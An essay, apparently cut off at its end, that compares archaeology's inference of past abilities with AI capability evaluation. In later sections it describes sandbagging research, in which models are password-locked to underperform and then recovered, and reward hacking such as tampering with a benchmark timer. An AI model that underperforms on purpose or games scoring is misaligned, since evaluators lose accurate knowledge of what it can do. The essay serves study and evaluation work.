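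The gap narrows as models grow. In the seven languages with the most text online, Chen and Jumelet found that it shrank from 23 points in the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 to 4 points in the 27-billion one. Languages with very little text online showed only a small gap at any size, but mainly because the models scored close to chance by either method and had little knowledge for a test to miss.

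Asking a model for its judgement can also give a better result than using the probabilities it assigns to sentences. The 31-billion-parameter assistant version of Gemma 4 scored 76% by probability and 82% when asked. Before assistant training, the same model scored 86% by probability and 84% when asked. That training seems to have changed the probabilities much more than the model's explicit judgements.

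The format of a question can also affect a model's answer more than its content does. Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026), in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, gave pairs of Ukrainian sentences, labelled with two letters, to 19 models and asked which sentence was standard usage. They presented each of the 1,444 pairs in both orders. Ten of the models chose the same letter on more than 95% of pairs, whichever sentence it stood for. For these models, a test that used only one order would have mostly measured a preference for a letter.

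A model with such a preference may still know something about the sentences. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 chose the same sentence in both orders on only 19% of pairs, but when the team averaged its leaning over the two orders, it favoured the correct sentence on 85% of pairs. Babarytskyi and colleagues attribute the 85% to the preference for a letter. This seems unlikely, because a steady preference would help the correct sentence in one order and hurt it about equally in the other. More probably, the model had some knowledge of the grammar that was usually too weak to change which letter it chose.

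Only four models answered consistently enough for the team to compare the two methods properly. Three did about equally well on both, and the fourth did modestly better when measured by probability. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that every model has hidden knowledge of grammar.

Probabilities can also hide knowledge, because they depend on how people write as well as on what is correct. The Ukrainian models often gave higher probability to non-standard phrases that Ukrainians commonly use. One model adapted for Ukrainian picked the correct option in 99% of pairs when asked, but gave it the higher probability in only 89%. However, its answers when asked were slightly too inconsistent to meet the study's standard.

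In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Pasternak (2026) found a larger effect of this sort with stressed words. "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" and "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" make different claims. Pasternak marked the stressed word with capitals, bold type or other formatting, and tested 17 models on 282 pairs in which the context suited only one version. Every model did better than chance when scored by probability. The smaller models did worse when asked than when scored by probability, but several of the larger Gemma 4 models did much better when asked.

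Pasternak's explanation is that models seldom emphasise words unprompted, so both versions are improbable and comparing them gives a noisy result. To test this, Pasternak replaced the formatting with random symbols, which models would be even less likely to write. Scores based on probability then fell proportionally more than scores based on asking the model to choose. Pasternak suggests that the two methods may measure different aspects of linguistic ability, loosely like a person's ability to produce sentences and to understand them.

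Wording can affect the result even when evaluators read a model's probabilities directly. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) gave 17 models 192 versions of a test that psychologists use with children. One character puts an object somewhere, and a second character moves it. The first character has a true belief about where the object is if they watched the move, and a false one if they were away. The team compared the probabilities each model gave to the two places as the ending of a sentence about where the first character "thinks" the object is, or where that character "goes to" get it.

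The version with "thinks" raised scores on false beliefs and lowered them on true ones. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that people often use the word when a belief is wrong, so the models have learned to associate it with false beliefs. They add that the models may still be able to reason about beliefs, but that this association may interfere. An evaluator who tested only false beliefs would have overrated the models with one wording and underrated them with the other.

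Archaeologists have no equivalent of these probabilities, because a stone tool bears no trace of the blows its maker nearly struck. Outside evaluators often lack them too, since the developers of closed models may give the public only the finished answers. Those evaluators can only ask the model questions.

### When a test is too easy

A test can also hide the difference between two models when it is saturated, meaning that both score near the highest possible mark. On a test of 40 tasks, a model that passes 38 and a model that passes 39 look much the same, but one of them may be able to do far harder things than any of the 40. The highest possible mark can be well below 100%, because some tasks contain mistakes that would make even a perfect model fail. On CyberGym, for example, models have to crash programs with known flaws, but about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the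 flaw, so the highest score a model can earn by skill is about 95%.

Saturation confused a public argument about Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. Anthropic had described the model as a leap in finding and exploiting software flaws. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on several security tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives two reasons for the similar scores. Some evaluators had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Many of the tests were also nearly saturated, so the stronger version that Anthropic released in April had little room to score higher.

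Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, then combined about 15 security benchmarks into one index. Two of them, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, were newer and not saturated. On the index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead. Both estimates are uncertain, with 90% intervals of 3–13 months and 1–5 months. Still, the sceptics had concluded that the models were similar when the tests were too limited to show the difference.

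Tests that are too hard also hide differences between weaker models. On CyScenarioBench, a set of long hacking scenarios, Mythos Preview completed 29% of runs and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 17%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark both scored zero, so their scores don't show whether one is better than the other.

The benchmarks in the index mostly measure how well models exploit known flaws. Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated test for finding new flaws in source code, so it had to rely on real-world evidence. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, after Mythos Preview became available.

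Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for the search, so the increase alone doesn't show that the new model was far better at finding flaws. An older model with the same funding might have found many of the same ones. Archaeologists face a similar problem when finds from one period increase just as more teams start digging at sites from that period. One case suggests that earlier models were already good at this work. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had reportedly used several AI tools before they tried Mythos Preview, and it found only one new flaw, a minor one. Epoch AI concludes that the model was clearly better at exploiting flaws, but that its lead in finding them is less certain.

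### Which models researchers test, and what they report

Many published results about AI come from models that were not the best available. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested named language models on practical tasks, mostly between 2022 and early 2026. They used a language model to extract details from each paper, then compared the paper's strongest model with the best one publicly available at the time of testing. They measured capability with Epoch AI's general index, on which GPT-5 scores 150.

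Among the 12,668 papers that could be scored, the median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 7.9 points behind Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about 4 points a year, because better models appeared faster than researchers adopted them.

The size of the gap depends on when the tests took place, and only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave a date. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. The median gap would have been 3.83 points if they had assumed a full year and 14.84 if they had assumed no delay. In the 746 papers that stated a test date and could be scored, the median gap was 3.52 points.

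That lower figure may not apply to the rest of the papers, because the ones that gave dates were not a random sample. Medical papers, for example, gave a date far more often than programming papers. The audit is good evidence that published tests lag behind the best models, but much weaker evidence of how far behind they are.

Besides using old models, researchers tested the smaller of two related models when the larger was available, such as GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o. Many also did not report settings that could change the result. Among full-text papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% reported whether that mode was on. Gringras and Salahshoor mention cost, limited access and publication delays as possible explanations but did not measure how much each contributes.

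About 52% of abstracts stated conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models in the study. This is like drawing conclusions about everyone alive at the time from one excavated cave. A doctor who reads in such an abstract that AI fails at diagnosis can't tell that the researchers tested a small model without tools.

A better model would not necessarily have succeeded. Gringras and Salahshoor warn that "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth", and they did not rerun any of the tests on newer models. If outdated models were a major source of negative results, one might expect papers with negative conclusions to have used models further behind the best available than papers with positive conclusions did. The audit did not find this pattern. Papers with negative conclusions used models that were an estimated 0.29 points closer to the best, with a 95% interval from 0.79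 points closer to 0.20 points further behind.

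## Abilities that go unused, and whether help reveals or creates them

Decay and badly designed tests hide evidence of abilities that somebody used or tried to use. People can also have abilities they never use, and archaeologists would find no trace of these even if every object had survived. The best-known case is Tasmania, where people undoubtedly had modern minds but made very few kinds of tool.

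### The small toolkit of Tasmania

People walked to Tasmania from Australia about 34,000 years ago. Rising seas flooded the land bridge between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago and cut off their descendants. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) puts the Tasmanian toolkit at about 24 items when Europeans arrived, the simplest technology of any known society of the time. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had almost all of these items and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, fishing nets and sewn bark canoes.

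The Tasmanians' ancestors used bone tools, but their descendants did not. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from about 7,000 years ago, and one for every fifteen from about 4,000 years ago. By about 3,500 years ago there were no bone tools. Fish bones also disappear from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, although one archaeologist has suggested that the earlier ones came from the guts of butchered seals.

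Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians gave these things up for good reasons. Grease and ochre might have protected them from the cold and wet better than clothing, and seals might have been a better source of food than fish. Henrich objects that people in similar places made different choices. Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, is colder than Tasmania but has similar resources, and its people fished with nets and barbed spears, hunted with bows and wore sewn skins. Making one of their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools.

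### How a population can lose a skill

Henrich's own explanation is that isolation left the Tasmanians with too few people to learn from. In his model, each of N people has a numerical level of skill at a task, such as making fishhooks. Every learner in the next generation tries to copy the most skilled person. Most end up worse than that expert, but a few do better through luck or experiment. Henrich (2006) later explained that "skill" includes knowledge.

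Two numbers describe the copying. The first, α, is how far the most common result falls below the expert's level, and it is large when a skill is hard to learn. The second, β, is how widely the results vary. Henrich assumes that they follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail, whose average lies 0.577β above its most common value. Two results follow:

- The best of N people is, on average, β × ln(N) above the average person.
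- The average learner ends up α − 0.577β below the expert.

The change in average skill from one generation to the next is the first quantity minus the second:

β × ln(N) − (α − 0.577β)

Skill therefore grows only if the best person is far enough above the average to make up for what learners lose in copying. This happens when N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577).

Mesoudi's programming tutorial *Model 9* illustrates the model with a simpler skill (α = 7) and a harder one (α = 9), both with β = 1. The table shows the formula's results if the number of learners falls from 5,000 to 1,000.

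| Skill | Change per generation, 5,000 learners | Change per generation, 1,000 learners | Learners needed to maintain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler (α = 7) | +2.1 | +0.5 | about 620 |
| Harder (α = 9) | +0.1 | −1.5 | about 4,550 |

After the population falls from 5,000 to 1,000, people keep getting better at the simpler skill, though more slowly, while the harder one declines. Individuals learn as well as before, but the best of 1,000 people is only 6.9 units above the average, compared with 8.5 for the best of 5,000. That is no longer enough to offset the 8.4 units that learners of the harder skill lose in copying.

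This fits Henrich's reading of the Tasmanian record, in which stone tools improved slightly while bone tools disappeared. From an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at European contact, he calculates that about 800 to 1,000 people would have been learning any one skill. But the values of α and β are only illustrative, and Henrich hopes experiments will supply real ones. Without them, the model shows only that isolation could have caused such losses.

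*Late Pleistocene Demography and the Appearance of Modern Human Behavior* (Powell, Shennan and Thomas, 2009) extended the model to many small groups with migration between them. Beyond about 50 groups, adding more made little difference. Contact between the groups mattered more, because migrants brought skills that local people could copy. When one region had ten times its neighbour's density of groups, average skill stayed higher there, even though people could move between the two.

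Powell and colleagues use this result to explain why many supposed signs of modern minds appeared in southern Africa 90,000–70,000 years ago, disappeared, and became common only after about 40,000 years ago. They attribute this pattern to changes in the density of groups and the contact between them, an explanation that doesn't require any change in cognitive capacity.

### Objections to the population models

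Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, question the assumption that every learner copies the most skilled person. Studies of small-scale societies suggest that children learn mostly from their parents. In simulations where learners copied only a parent or the most common behaviour, population size had no effect on skill.

Henrich had anticipated part of this objection. If learners sometimes copy the best person and otherwise copy a parent, skill changes more slowly, but the number of learners needed to maintain it stays the same. The two results are compatible because population size stops mattering only if learners never seek out the best person. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether Tasmanian toolmakers ever learned from the most skilled people outside their own families. Vaesen and colleagues see no evidence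 that any ancient population learned the way Henrich assumes, and add that people can make up for losing a gifted teacher by practising more.

Their objection about the Tasmanian evidence is more damaging. They argue that bone points are the only kind of artefact the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. The Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, waterproof shelters and bark canoes, which were all harder to make. If isolation had destroyed the most difficult skills first, bone points should have outlasted the baskets.

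Vaesen and colleagues also looked for studies that tested population size alongside at least one other possible cause of complex technology. Two of the eight they found supported an effect of population size. In four of the other six, complexity was related only to environmental risk. Mesoudi thinks that population size is not the only cause of cultural gains and losses, but that researchers cannot ignore it.

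The critique casts doubt on a shortage of teachers as the explanation for the loss of bone points. It does less to explain why the Tasmanians never had many of the tools their neighbours used. But neither side attributes the small toolkit to a lack of intelligence, so on either account an archaeologist would be wrong to infer the Tasmanians' cognitive capacities from it.

### Abilities that belong to groups

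Sterelny argues that some capacities belong to groups and not to individuals. One example is the ability to keep a difficult craft going for a thousand years, which depends on how many experts there are, how easily learners can reach them, and how the community organises children's learning. These are features of a group, and even a very intelligent person does not have them alone.

A Tasmanian in 1700 who had never seen a fishhook could not have made one without instruction, but could presumably have learned from a mainlander. Henrich mentions that European practices spread rapidly among the Tasmanians, which suggests that they could learn unfamiliar techniques. If a capacity is what someone could do under suitable conditions, whether this person had the capacity to make fishhooks depends on whether those conditions may include a teacher. If they may include years of teaching, almost every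 healthy person has the capacity for almost every human skill, and the word no longer distinguishes people who can make fishhooks from people who can't.

### Who can make a stone flake without being shown?

Researchers have run into the same problem in experiments on the oldest stone tools. Toolmakers of the Oldowan, an industry that began about 2.6 million years ago, made sharp flakes by striking stones together, a process called knapping. Some archaeologists think people could learn knapping only by copying others, so they treat Oldowan tools as the earliest evidence of human-like culture.

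In the early 1990s, the archaeologist Nicholas Toth and his colleagues showed a bonobo named Kanzi how to strike flakes from a stone. Kanzi learned to make flakes and used them to cut a cord and open a box that held a reward. He also found that he could make them by throwing the stone against a hard floor, which nobody had shown him. Kanzi had grown up among people who taught him to communicate with symbols, so it is unclear how much of his success came from the demonstrations, his upbringing or abilities that all bonobos share.

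Apes without such an upbringing have mostly failed. Bandini, Motes-Rodrigo and colleagues (2021), in *Naïve, unenculturated chimpanzees fail to make and use flaked stone tools*, tested eleven chimpanzees new to the task under several conditions, and none succeeded. But the sample was small. Even if about 24% of chimpanzees could do it, a random sample of eleven would include none of them 5% of the time. Bandini and Tennie (2023), in *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make...*, found that untrained adults did not learn the skill from others either. Demonstrations alone therefore probably do not explain Kanzi's success, although he also differed from these chimpanzees in species and experience.

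In one study, untrained orangutans struck a stone against a fixed surface without being shown how. This is one of four techniques that archaeologists associate with early knapping, and the orangutans did not discover the other three.

In *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission*, Snyder, Reeves and Tennie (2022) ran a similar test on 28 adults in south-western Germany. Each participant was tested alone for up to four hours and received a river cobble, a granite block, a painted glass hemisphere and a box held shut by a taut rope, with a reward inside. The experimenter followed a script that never mentioned cutting and called everything an "object". Participants filled in a questionnaire about what they already knew only after the test, so that its questions could not give them hints.

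The questionnaire showed that 25 of the 28 participants had never seen or tried knapping. All 25 still used at least one knapping technique, and 22 made and used a cutting tool without prompting. Together, the 25 discovered all four early techniques. Two had never heard of stone tools, and both made their first one in less than 25 minutes. Cutting was seldom the first idea. On average, the 28 made about 18 attempts to open the box in other ways, such as pounding the rope or untwisting its fibres, before they broke off a usable edge.

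This is strong evidence that modern people do not need to copy the technique from anyone. Earlier experiments had shown that teaching helps people knap better, not that they need it. Participants in those experiments learned to knap within a few minutes, while participants in this one took an average of 36 minutes to make their first usable break. Demonstrations therefore seem to speed up something people could eventually have worked out alone.

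The result is weaker evidence about the makers of the first Oldowan tools. Snyder and colleagues argue that one untaught success in any species would show that a technique does not require copying, but it would show this only for a species with similar abilities. Most of the German adults had seen stone tools before, and presumably all had handled knives and seen broken glass. Their material also broke easily and came in a convenient shape. Their flakes still differed slightly from Oldowan ones, and nobody has shown that an untaught person would eventually reach the skill of the best Oldowan knappers.

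Snyder and colleagues distinguish know-how, the technique itself, from know-what and know-where, such as which stones break well and where to find them. Early hominins living among toolmakers would have encountered the right stones and carcasses more often, and so might each have rediscovered knapping without copying it. Snyder and colleagues describe this influence as "more akin to catalyzation than to copying". The experiment supplied know-what and know-where by giving participants suitable materials and a reason to use them, but participants had to work out the know-how themselves.

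### What it means for a model to be able to do something

AI evaluators mainly use two kinds of help that raise the same question of whether help reveals an ability or creates it. One is putting solved examples in the prompt before the test question. This leaves the model's parameters unchanged, and the examples have no effect once they are removed. The other is fine-tuning, additional training that changes the parameters. A larger token budget seldom raises this question, because it gives the model more room to work but no information about the task.

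Evaluators can run the same model with and without solved examples in the prompt as often as they like. Research on people or apes has no real equivalent, because a demonstration leaves a lasting change in the brain of whoever watches it, so nobody could test Kanzi again as he was before his lessons.

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt an old idea from the philosophy of human abilities, roughly that someone has an ability if they would succeed if they tried. In their version, a model can do a task if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. They count a model as trying when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task, and they do not assume that the model has intentions.

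They suggest checking this by changing the question. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is trying to add, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when the word "plus" replaces the plus sign. If the prompt had told it to answer 57 to every question, it would still be correct the first time, but its answer would not change when 23 became 24. Changing the question also exposes memorised answers, because a model that has only memorised them will fail on similar questions it has not seen.

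On this account, solved examples help partly by showing the model which task to attempt, so they supply something like know-what. Letting the model write out its reasoning makes success more likely once it is attempting the task. A model trained on human ratings to decline harmful requests mostly tries less often but keeps the underlying ability, like a person who knows how to do something and doesn't do it. Harding and Sharadin note that such training changes the model little and that modest further training can undo it.

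The account has trouble with a model that training has made completely unable to try. Perhaps the model would still succeed if it tried, but most people would say that it had lost the ability. Philosophers discuss the same problem in humans, such as a person who could dance if they weren't so nervous about trying. Harding and Sharadin mention that the account could be repaired by requiring some action that the model is actually likely to take and that would lead to success.

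Cases where the prompt supplies the method are harder to classify. Suppose an evaluator invents a cipher and puts complete instructions for it in the prompt, and the model then decodes messages reliably. It would be more accurate to say that the model could already follow instructions of this difficulty than that it could already decode the cipher, because it got the method from the prompt. The case is harder because the model was trying and succeeded without any change to its parameters, so it seems to have had the ability all along.

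Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its structure and parameters, so they hold that fine-tuning produces a different model, whose success does not directly show what the original could do. But if the fine-tuning took very little computation compared with the original training, they treat the new model's success as indirect evidence that the original already had the ability. They suggest that the amount of computation needed could measure how hard an ability is to bring out.

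### Tests in which the answer is known

Researchers can test an elicitation method on a model whose ability they have already established. In a design that Greenblatt and colleagues introduced in 2024, researchers train a model to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. They measure its performance with the password, then remove the password, apply the method, and measure how much of the lost performance returns. Archaeologists can similarly test a criterion on living foragers, but they cannot suppress an ability and then try to recover it.

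*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, found that training on a single correct demonstration restored the hidden performance of every suppressed model but also raised the scores of some ordinary models. A higher score after such training therefore doesn't prove that the model had been holding back. The training may instead have clarified what kind of answer the evaluator wanted, or taught the model something new.

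The method may also work less well outside the laboratory. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to restore than models whose performance is low for other reasons. They tested only ten models, too few to estimate how often the method would succeed. Evaluators can use known-answer tests to show that the detection probability d is high for one kind of hidden ability, but they would be guessing if they used the same figure for another kind.

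Other researchers have recovered suppressed performance without giving the model any examples. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) gave four models with published parameters multiple-choice questions under two sets of instructions, one to answer correctly and one that gave the model a reason to answer wrongly. They then compared how each model's attention heads worked together in the two conditions. Attention heads are the components that carry information between parts of a text.

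Switching off the small share of heads whose links to related heads had weakened most restored much of the suppressed performance. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads restored less on average in all 16 combinations of model and method of grouping heads. Accuracy under the honest instructions fell by at most 1.25 percentage points.

Switching off part of a network adds no facts about the questions, so it probably didn't teach the model the answers. A gain from switching off part of the network is therefore better evidence of an existing ability than a gain from fine-tuning would be. But Niyigaba and colleagues chose which heads to switch off by comparing the suppressed model with the same model answering honestly. An evaluator who does not know what a model can do may have no honest performance to use in that comparison.

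### How to tell revealing from teaching

The content of the help is often the most useful evidence of whether it revealed an ability or created one. Suppose a model answers 30% of 400 factual questions correctly, and an evaluator then trains it on one other question and its answer. If its score on the 400 rises to 80%, the example cannot have supplied the missing facts, so the model must already have had them. The example may have shown it the expected format, or that it should answer seriously.

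Giving a model less help usually leaves less room for teaching, but a one-page prompt can contain a complete method, as with the cipher, while a thousand examples may only repeat what the evaluator wants. Evaluators can distinguish teaching a method from clarifying the task by giving help in stages. They might first describe the task, then show the form of a good answer, and only then explain how to find one. If the model succeeds before the last stage, it supplied the method itself.

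Another check is to give the same help to a weaker system. Suppose ten solved examples raise a strong model's score from 20% to 70%. If they raise a weaker model's score from 20% to only 25%, the strong model must have contributed something beyond the examples. If the weaker model reaches 65%, the examples probably contain most of what either model needed.

In this comparison, the strong model may gain more because it is better at learning from examples in general. Similarly, if a chimpanzee fails after seeing the same demonstrations as Kanzi, this shows that the demonstrations are not sufficient by themselves, but Kanzi may still have been unable to make flakes before he saw them. The comparison between models is more informative if both learn an invented task at the same rate, since a difference on the real task is then harder to attribute to faster learning.

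It also helps to test whether the improvement extends beyond the examples. Kanzi's throwing technique is better evidence of his own understanding than a close copy of Toth's movements would have been. An evaluator can fine-tune a model on one type of programming error and test it on types that need different knowledge. Success suggests that the training brought out a broader ability, though the model may instead have learned a general method from the examples.

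Finally, evaluators can plot the score against the amount of help. A sharp rise after one or two examples, followed by a plateau, suggests that the model already had the ability and needed only a cue. If the score keeps rising with every hundred examples, the model is more likely to be learning the ability. Many real curves will probably show a jump followed by a slow rise, and evaluators can report those two gains separately.

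## Traces that need less ability than they seem to

Investigators can also credit people or models with abilities they lack. An artefact sets a lower bound on its maker's abilities only if archaeologists know the least demanding way to make it, and sometimes they discover an easier way much later. This happened with the birch bark glue that Neanderthals made.

### Neanderthal birch tar

Birch trees don't ooze a sticky resin, so making glue from them requires heating the bark until it yields tar. Neanderthals were doing this in Italy at least 190,000 years ago, and they used the tar to fix stone tools to handles. Researchers long believed that the bark had to be heated with very little air, so they experimented with pits, clay structures and sealed vessels. Kozowyk, Soressi and colleagues (2017), in *Experimental methods for the Palaeolithic dry distillation of birch bark*, describe the usual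 view that such a process required forward planning, knowledge of materials and abstraction.

Schmidt, Blessing and colleagues (2019), in *Birch tar production does not prove Neanderthal behavioral complexity*, found an easier way to make birch tar. They burned bark in the open beside river stones and scraped off the tar that condensed on them. After three hours they had a usable amount. As the University of Tübingen reported in *One argument for Neanderthal genius debunked* (2019), they used the tar to glue a stone scraper to a wooden handle, then cleaned the tough membrane from a calf's thigh bone with it. The joint held, and the glue was stronger than tar from the airless methods.

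Birch bark is good tinder, so someone lighting a fire near a stone could have made tar by accident, noticed that it was sticky and done it again. The experiment showed that a lump of tar is not, by itself, evidence of planning, though it didn't show that any Neanderthal made tar this way. To infer planning from a lump of tar, archaeologists would first have to find out how Neanderthals made it.

In *Production method of the Königsaue birch tar documents cumulative culture in Neanderthals*, Schmidt, Koch and colleagues (2023) examined two small lumps of birch tar, between 45,000 and 80,000 years old, from a former lakeshore in Germany. For comparison, they made 61 tar samples, 31 by two methods above ground and 30 by three methods underground. In the underground methods, a separate fire or embers heat the bark while soil keeps out much of the air, and the tar forms out of sight.

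The team measured which wavelengths of infrared light each sample absorbed, because different molecules absorb different wavelengths. The most useful difference came from suberin, a tough polymer in the bark. Its signal was clear in all 30 underground samples and weak or absent in the other 31, probably because tar carries suberin with it when it drips out of the bark but not when it evaporates. Both ancient lumps had the signal. The team also tested the lumps and two modern samples, one made above ground and one underground, for soot compounds, and found them only in the sample made above ground. That comparison is limited by having only one modern sample of each kind.

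Schmidt and colleagues concluded that Neanderthals made both lumps underground, where nobody can watch the tar form or correct a mistake. They think nobody would have invented such a method from nothing, so Neanderthals must have improved on a simpler one and taught the result to others. This inference is less secure than the chemistry because nobody knows how Neanderthals made the much older Italian tar, so the simpler method is an assumption.

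The chemical evidence was soon called into question too. Kozowyk, Baron and Langejans (2023), in *Identifying Palaeolithic birch tar production techniques*, tested markers that distinguish ways of making tar in ceramic pots. One marker, behenic acid, was supposed to indicate that tar had dripped into a separate, cooler chamber. They found it in both samples they had made by burning bark beside an open stone. Schmidt and colleagues had found none in their sample from that method, so the same technique can leave different chemical traces in different experiments.

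Kozowyk, Langejans and Poulis (2025), in *Suberin-related bands identified with FTIR are unreliable to differentiate Neanderthal tar production strategies*, analysed 87 new tar samples, 48 of them made above ground. More than ten of the 48 had a suberin signal at least as strong as that of tar made in a pit. The 2023 study had found no such exception in 31 samples, but by the rule of three this was compatible with an exception rate of up to about 10%. The new rate was above 20%, though part of the difference may come from the teams' different infrared techniques. Kozowyk and colleagues suggest that the age of the tree, the season and the mix of inner and outer bark could also matter.

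A statistical comparison of the whole spectra still separated the methods fairly well, but mainly because of two peaks that change with heat. In another experiment, 85 minutes of heating reversed the peaks' relative heights and made a tar look more like the typical underground samples. A Neanderthal might have caused the same change by softening an old lump to reuse it.

Burial could also have added suberin. Peat surrounded the German lumps, plant roots contain suberin, and Schmidt and colleagues themselves attributed other compounds in the lumps to the soil. Nobody has tested whether suberin can pass from soil into tar.

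The dispute is still open. Kozowyk and colleagues haven't shown that Neanderthals made the lumps above ground, and they consider the 2023 patterns worth exploring. The suberin is still some evidence for an underground method, but it is much weaker evidence than it seemed in 2023. Both sides agree that archaeologists need to identify the method before drawing conclusions about minds, as Schmidt and Tennie (2024) insist in *Problems with two recent Petri net analyses of Neanderthal adhesive technology*.

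### Burials and cave paintings

*Homo naledi* was a small-brained hominin whose bones lie about 30 metres underground in the Rising Star cave system in South Africa. The best estimates put them there between about 335,000 and 241,000 years ago. In *Evidence for deliberate burial of the dead by Homo naledi*, Berger, Makhubela and colleagues report that some bones were still joined as in life and that sediment held them in place. They infer that something covered the bodies before the flesh rotted, and argue that other members of the species buried them. But waterborne sediment or slumping ground can also cover bodies that have settled into a natural hollow.

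The first version of the paper, in 2023, met strong criticism. *No Geoarchaeological Evidence for Deliberate Burial by Homo naledi* (Foecke, Queffelec and Pickering) rejected the chemical evidence from the sediments. *No scientific evidence that Homo naledi buried their dead* (Martinón-Torres, Garate and colleagues, 2023) also disputed a related claim that the species had engraved the cave walls. Garate said in a statement from Griffith University that weathering or animal claws can make similar marks.

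Berger and colleagues revised the paper extensively, and its two reviewers then disagreed. One, who had asked for a reconstruction of how the bodies decayed and the bones shifted, found the new version convincing and approved of the team's decision not to infer symbolic behaviour. The other thought it was still unclear how the hominins had entered the cave. Today's route is long and very narrow, but in 2021 Robbins and colleagues, including Berger, proposed an easier one through an opening in the roof of another chamber.

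An easier route would make the bodies' presence less remarkable, because individuals could have wandered in and died. But it doesn't clearly favour a natural explanation, because anyone using it would still have had to climb a rock sill about 5 metres high, which would have kept out floodwater and most other animals.

A study of proteins from 23 teeth, published in *Cell* in June 2026, found no sign of males. Wits University's *Protein analysis of Homo naledi fossils finds zero male markers* (2026) presents this as a hint of a single-sex burial site, but Killgrove (2026), in *A weird result from an already weird hominin*, reports that experts are unsure what to make of it. Chance is an unlikely explanation. If the teeth came from ten individuals in a population with equal numbers of each sex, all ten would be female only about once in a thousand times. But a group of females who sheltered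 in the cave and died there would leave the same teeth as a female cemetery. The test also infers that an individual is female from the absence of a male marker.

The main question about paintings in Spanish caves is when people made them. Water seeping down a cave wall can leave a mineral crust that contains uranium but almost no thorium. The uranium slowly decays into thorium, so the ratio of the two gives the crust's age, and any paint underneath must be older. In 2018 Hoffmann and colleagues used this method to calculate the disputed minimum age of 64,800 years mentioned earlier, which would place the painting well before the earliest known *Homo sapiens* in Spain.

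Critics reply that water can later wash uranium out of a crust and make it seem too old. In the simplest case, a 40,000-year-old crust that had recently lost just under a third of its uranium would appear to be about 65,000 years old. Dating the crust in layers helps check for this, because the layers should get steadily older towards the paint, and a loss of uranium would often disturb that order. Critics also question whether every dated crust lies on top of deliberate painting. Even a correct date would not identify the artist with certainty, because Schmidt and colleagues cite research indicating that *Homo sapiens* may have reached southern Greece even earlier.

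### One trace, several possible causes

In each of these cases, different processes can produce the same result, a problem archaeologists call equifinality. Tar may come from a planned underground process or an ordinary fire, and a skeleton may have been buried by people or by a mudslide. A trace is strong evidence for the more demanding process only if the other would rarely leave it.

Researchers can estimate how often that happens only for processes they have thought of. Before 2019, an archaeologist would probably have said that tar almost never forms without careful control of the air supply, and would have treated a lump of it as nearly conclusive evidence of skill. Investigators should therefore allow for an undiscovered, easier process, especially when few people have looked for one. Experiments like the one with the river stones are valuable because researchers can use them to look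 for easier processes.

### How a model can pass a test without the ability

A high test score can also have several causes, including memorisation, which can occur when a model's training text includes the test questions and their answers. Suppose 60 of a test's 200 questions were already online. If the model remembers the answers to all 60 but can solve only 40% of the other 140, it still scores 58%. An evaluator who knows which questions were online can score the two groups separately. Otherwise, the evaluator can write new questions that require the same ability.

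A model can also exploit a flaw in the scoring rule. If the task is to make a program run faster and the score depends on a timer, the model might tamper with the timer and leave the program as slow as before. AI developers call this reward hacking, and Anthropic discusses it in the April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the company's tests of the model. The score then overstates the model's skill at speeding up programs. But finding the flaw also takes skill, and evaluators who worry about models evading controls may care more about that skill. Evaluators can often read the log to see what the model did, while archaeologists have no such record of Neanderthals making tar.

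The scaffold may also supply part of the ability. Some scaffolds keep track of the plan for the model, and some can turn occasional success into a reliable pass. Suppose a model solves a task on one attempt in five. If the scaffold checks each answer and allows up to ten independent attempts, the system will pass about 89% of the time. Someone who uses the model without a way to check its answers will still get a wrong answer four times out of five.

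Even without such faults, models with equal benchmark scores can differ greatly in practical ability. Suppose two models score about the same on a set of benchmarks, but when a research group gives them tasks from its own work and grades the results by hand, one averages 80% and the other 60%.

The weaker model might rely too much on its first attempt or fail to pick out the key findings, even if it hasn't memorised answers or cheated. Many benchmarks wouldn't reveal these weaknesses, because they use well-defined questions whose answers a program can check. A test on real work has limits too, since another employer's tasks might produce a different gap.

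### From patchy success to a missing ability

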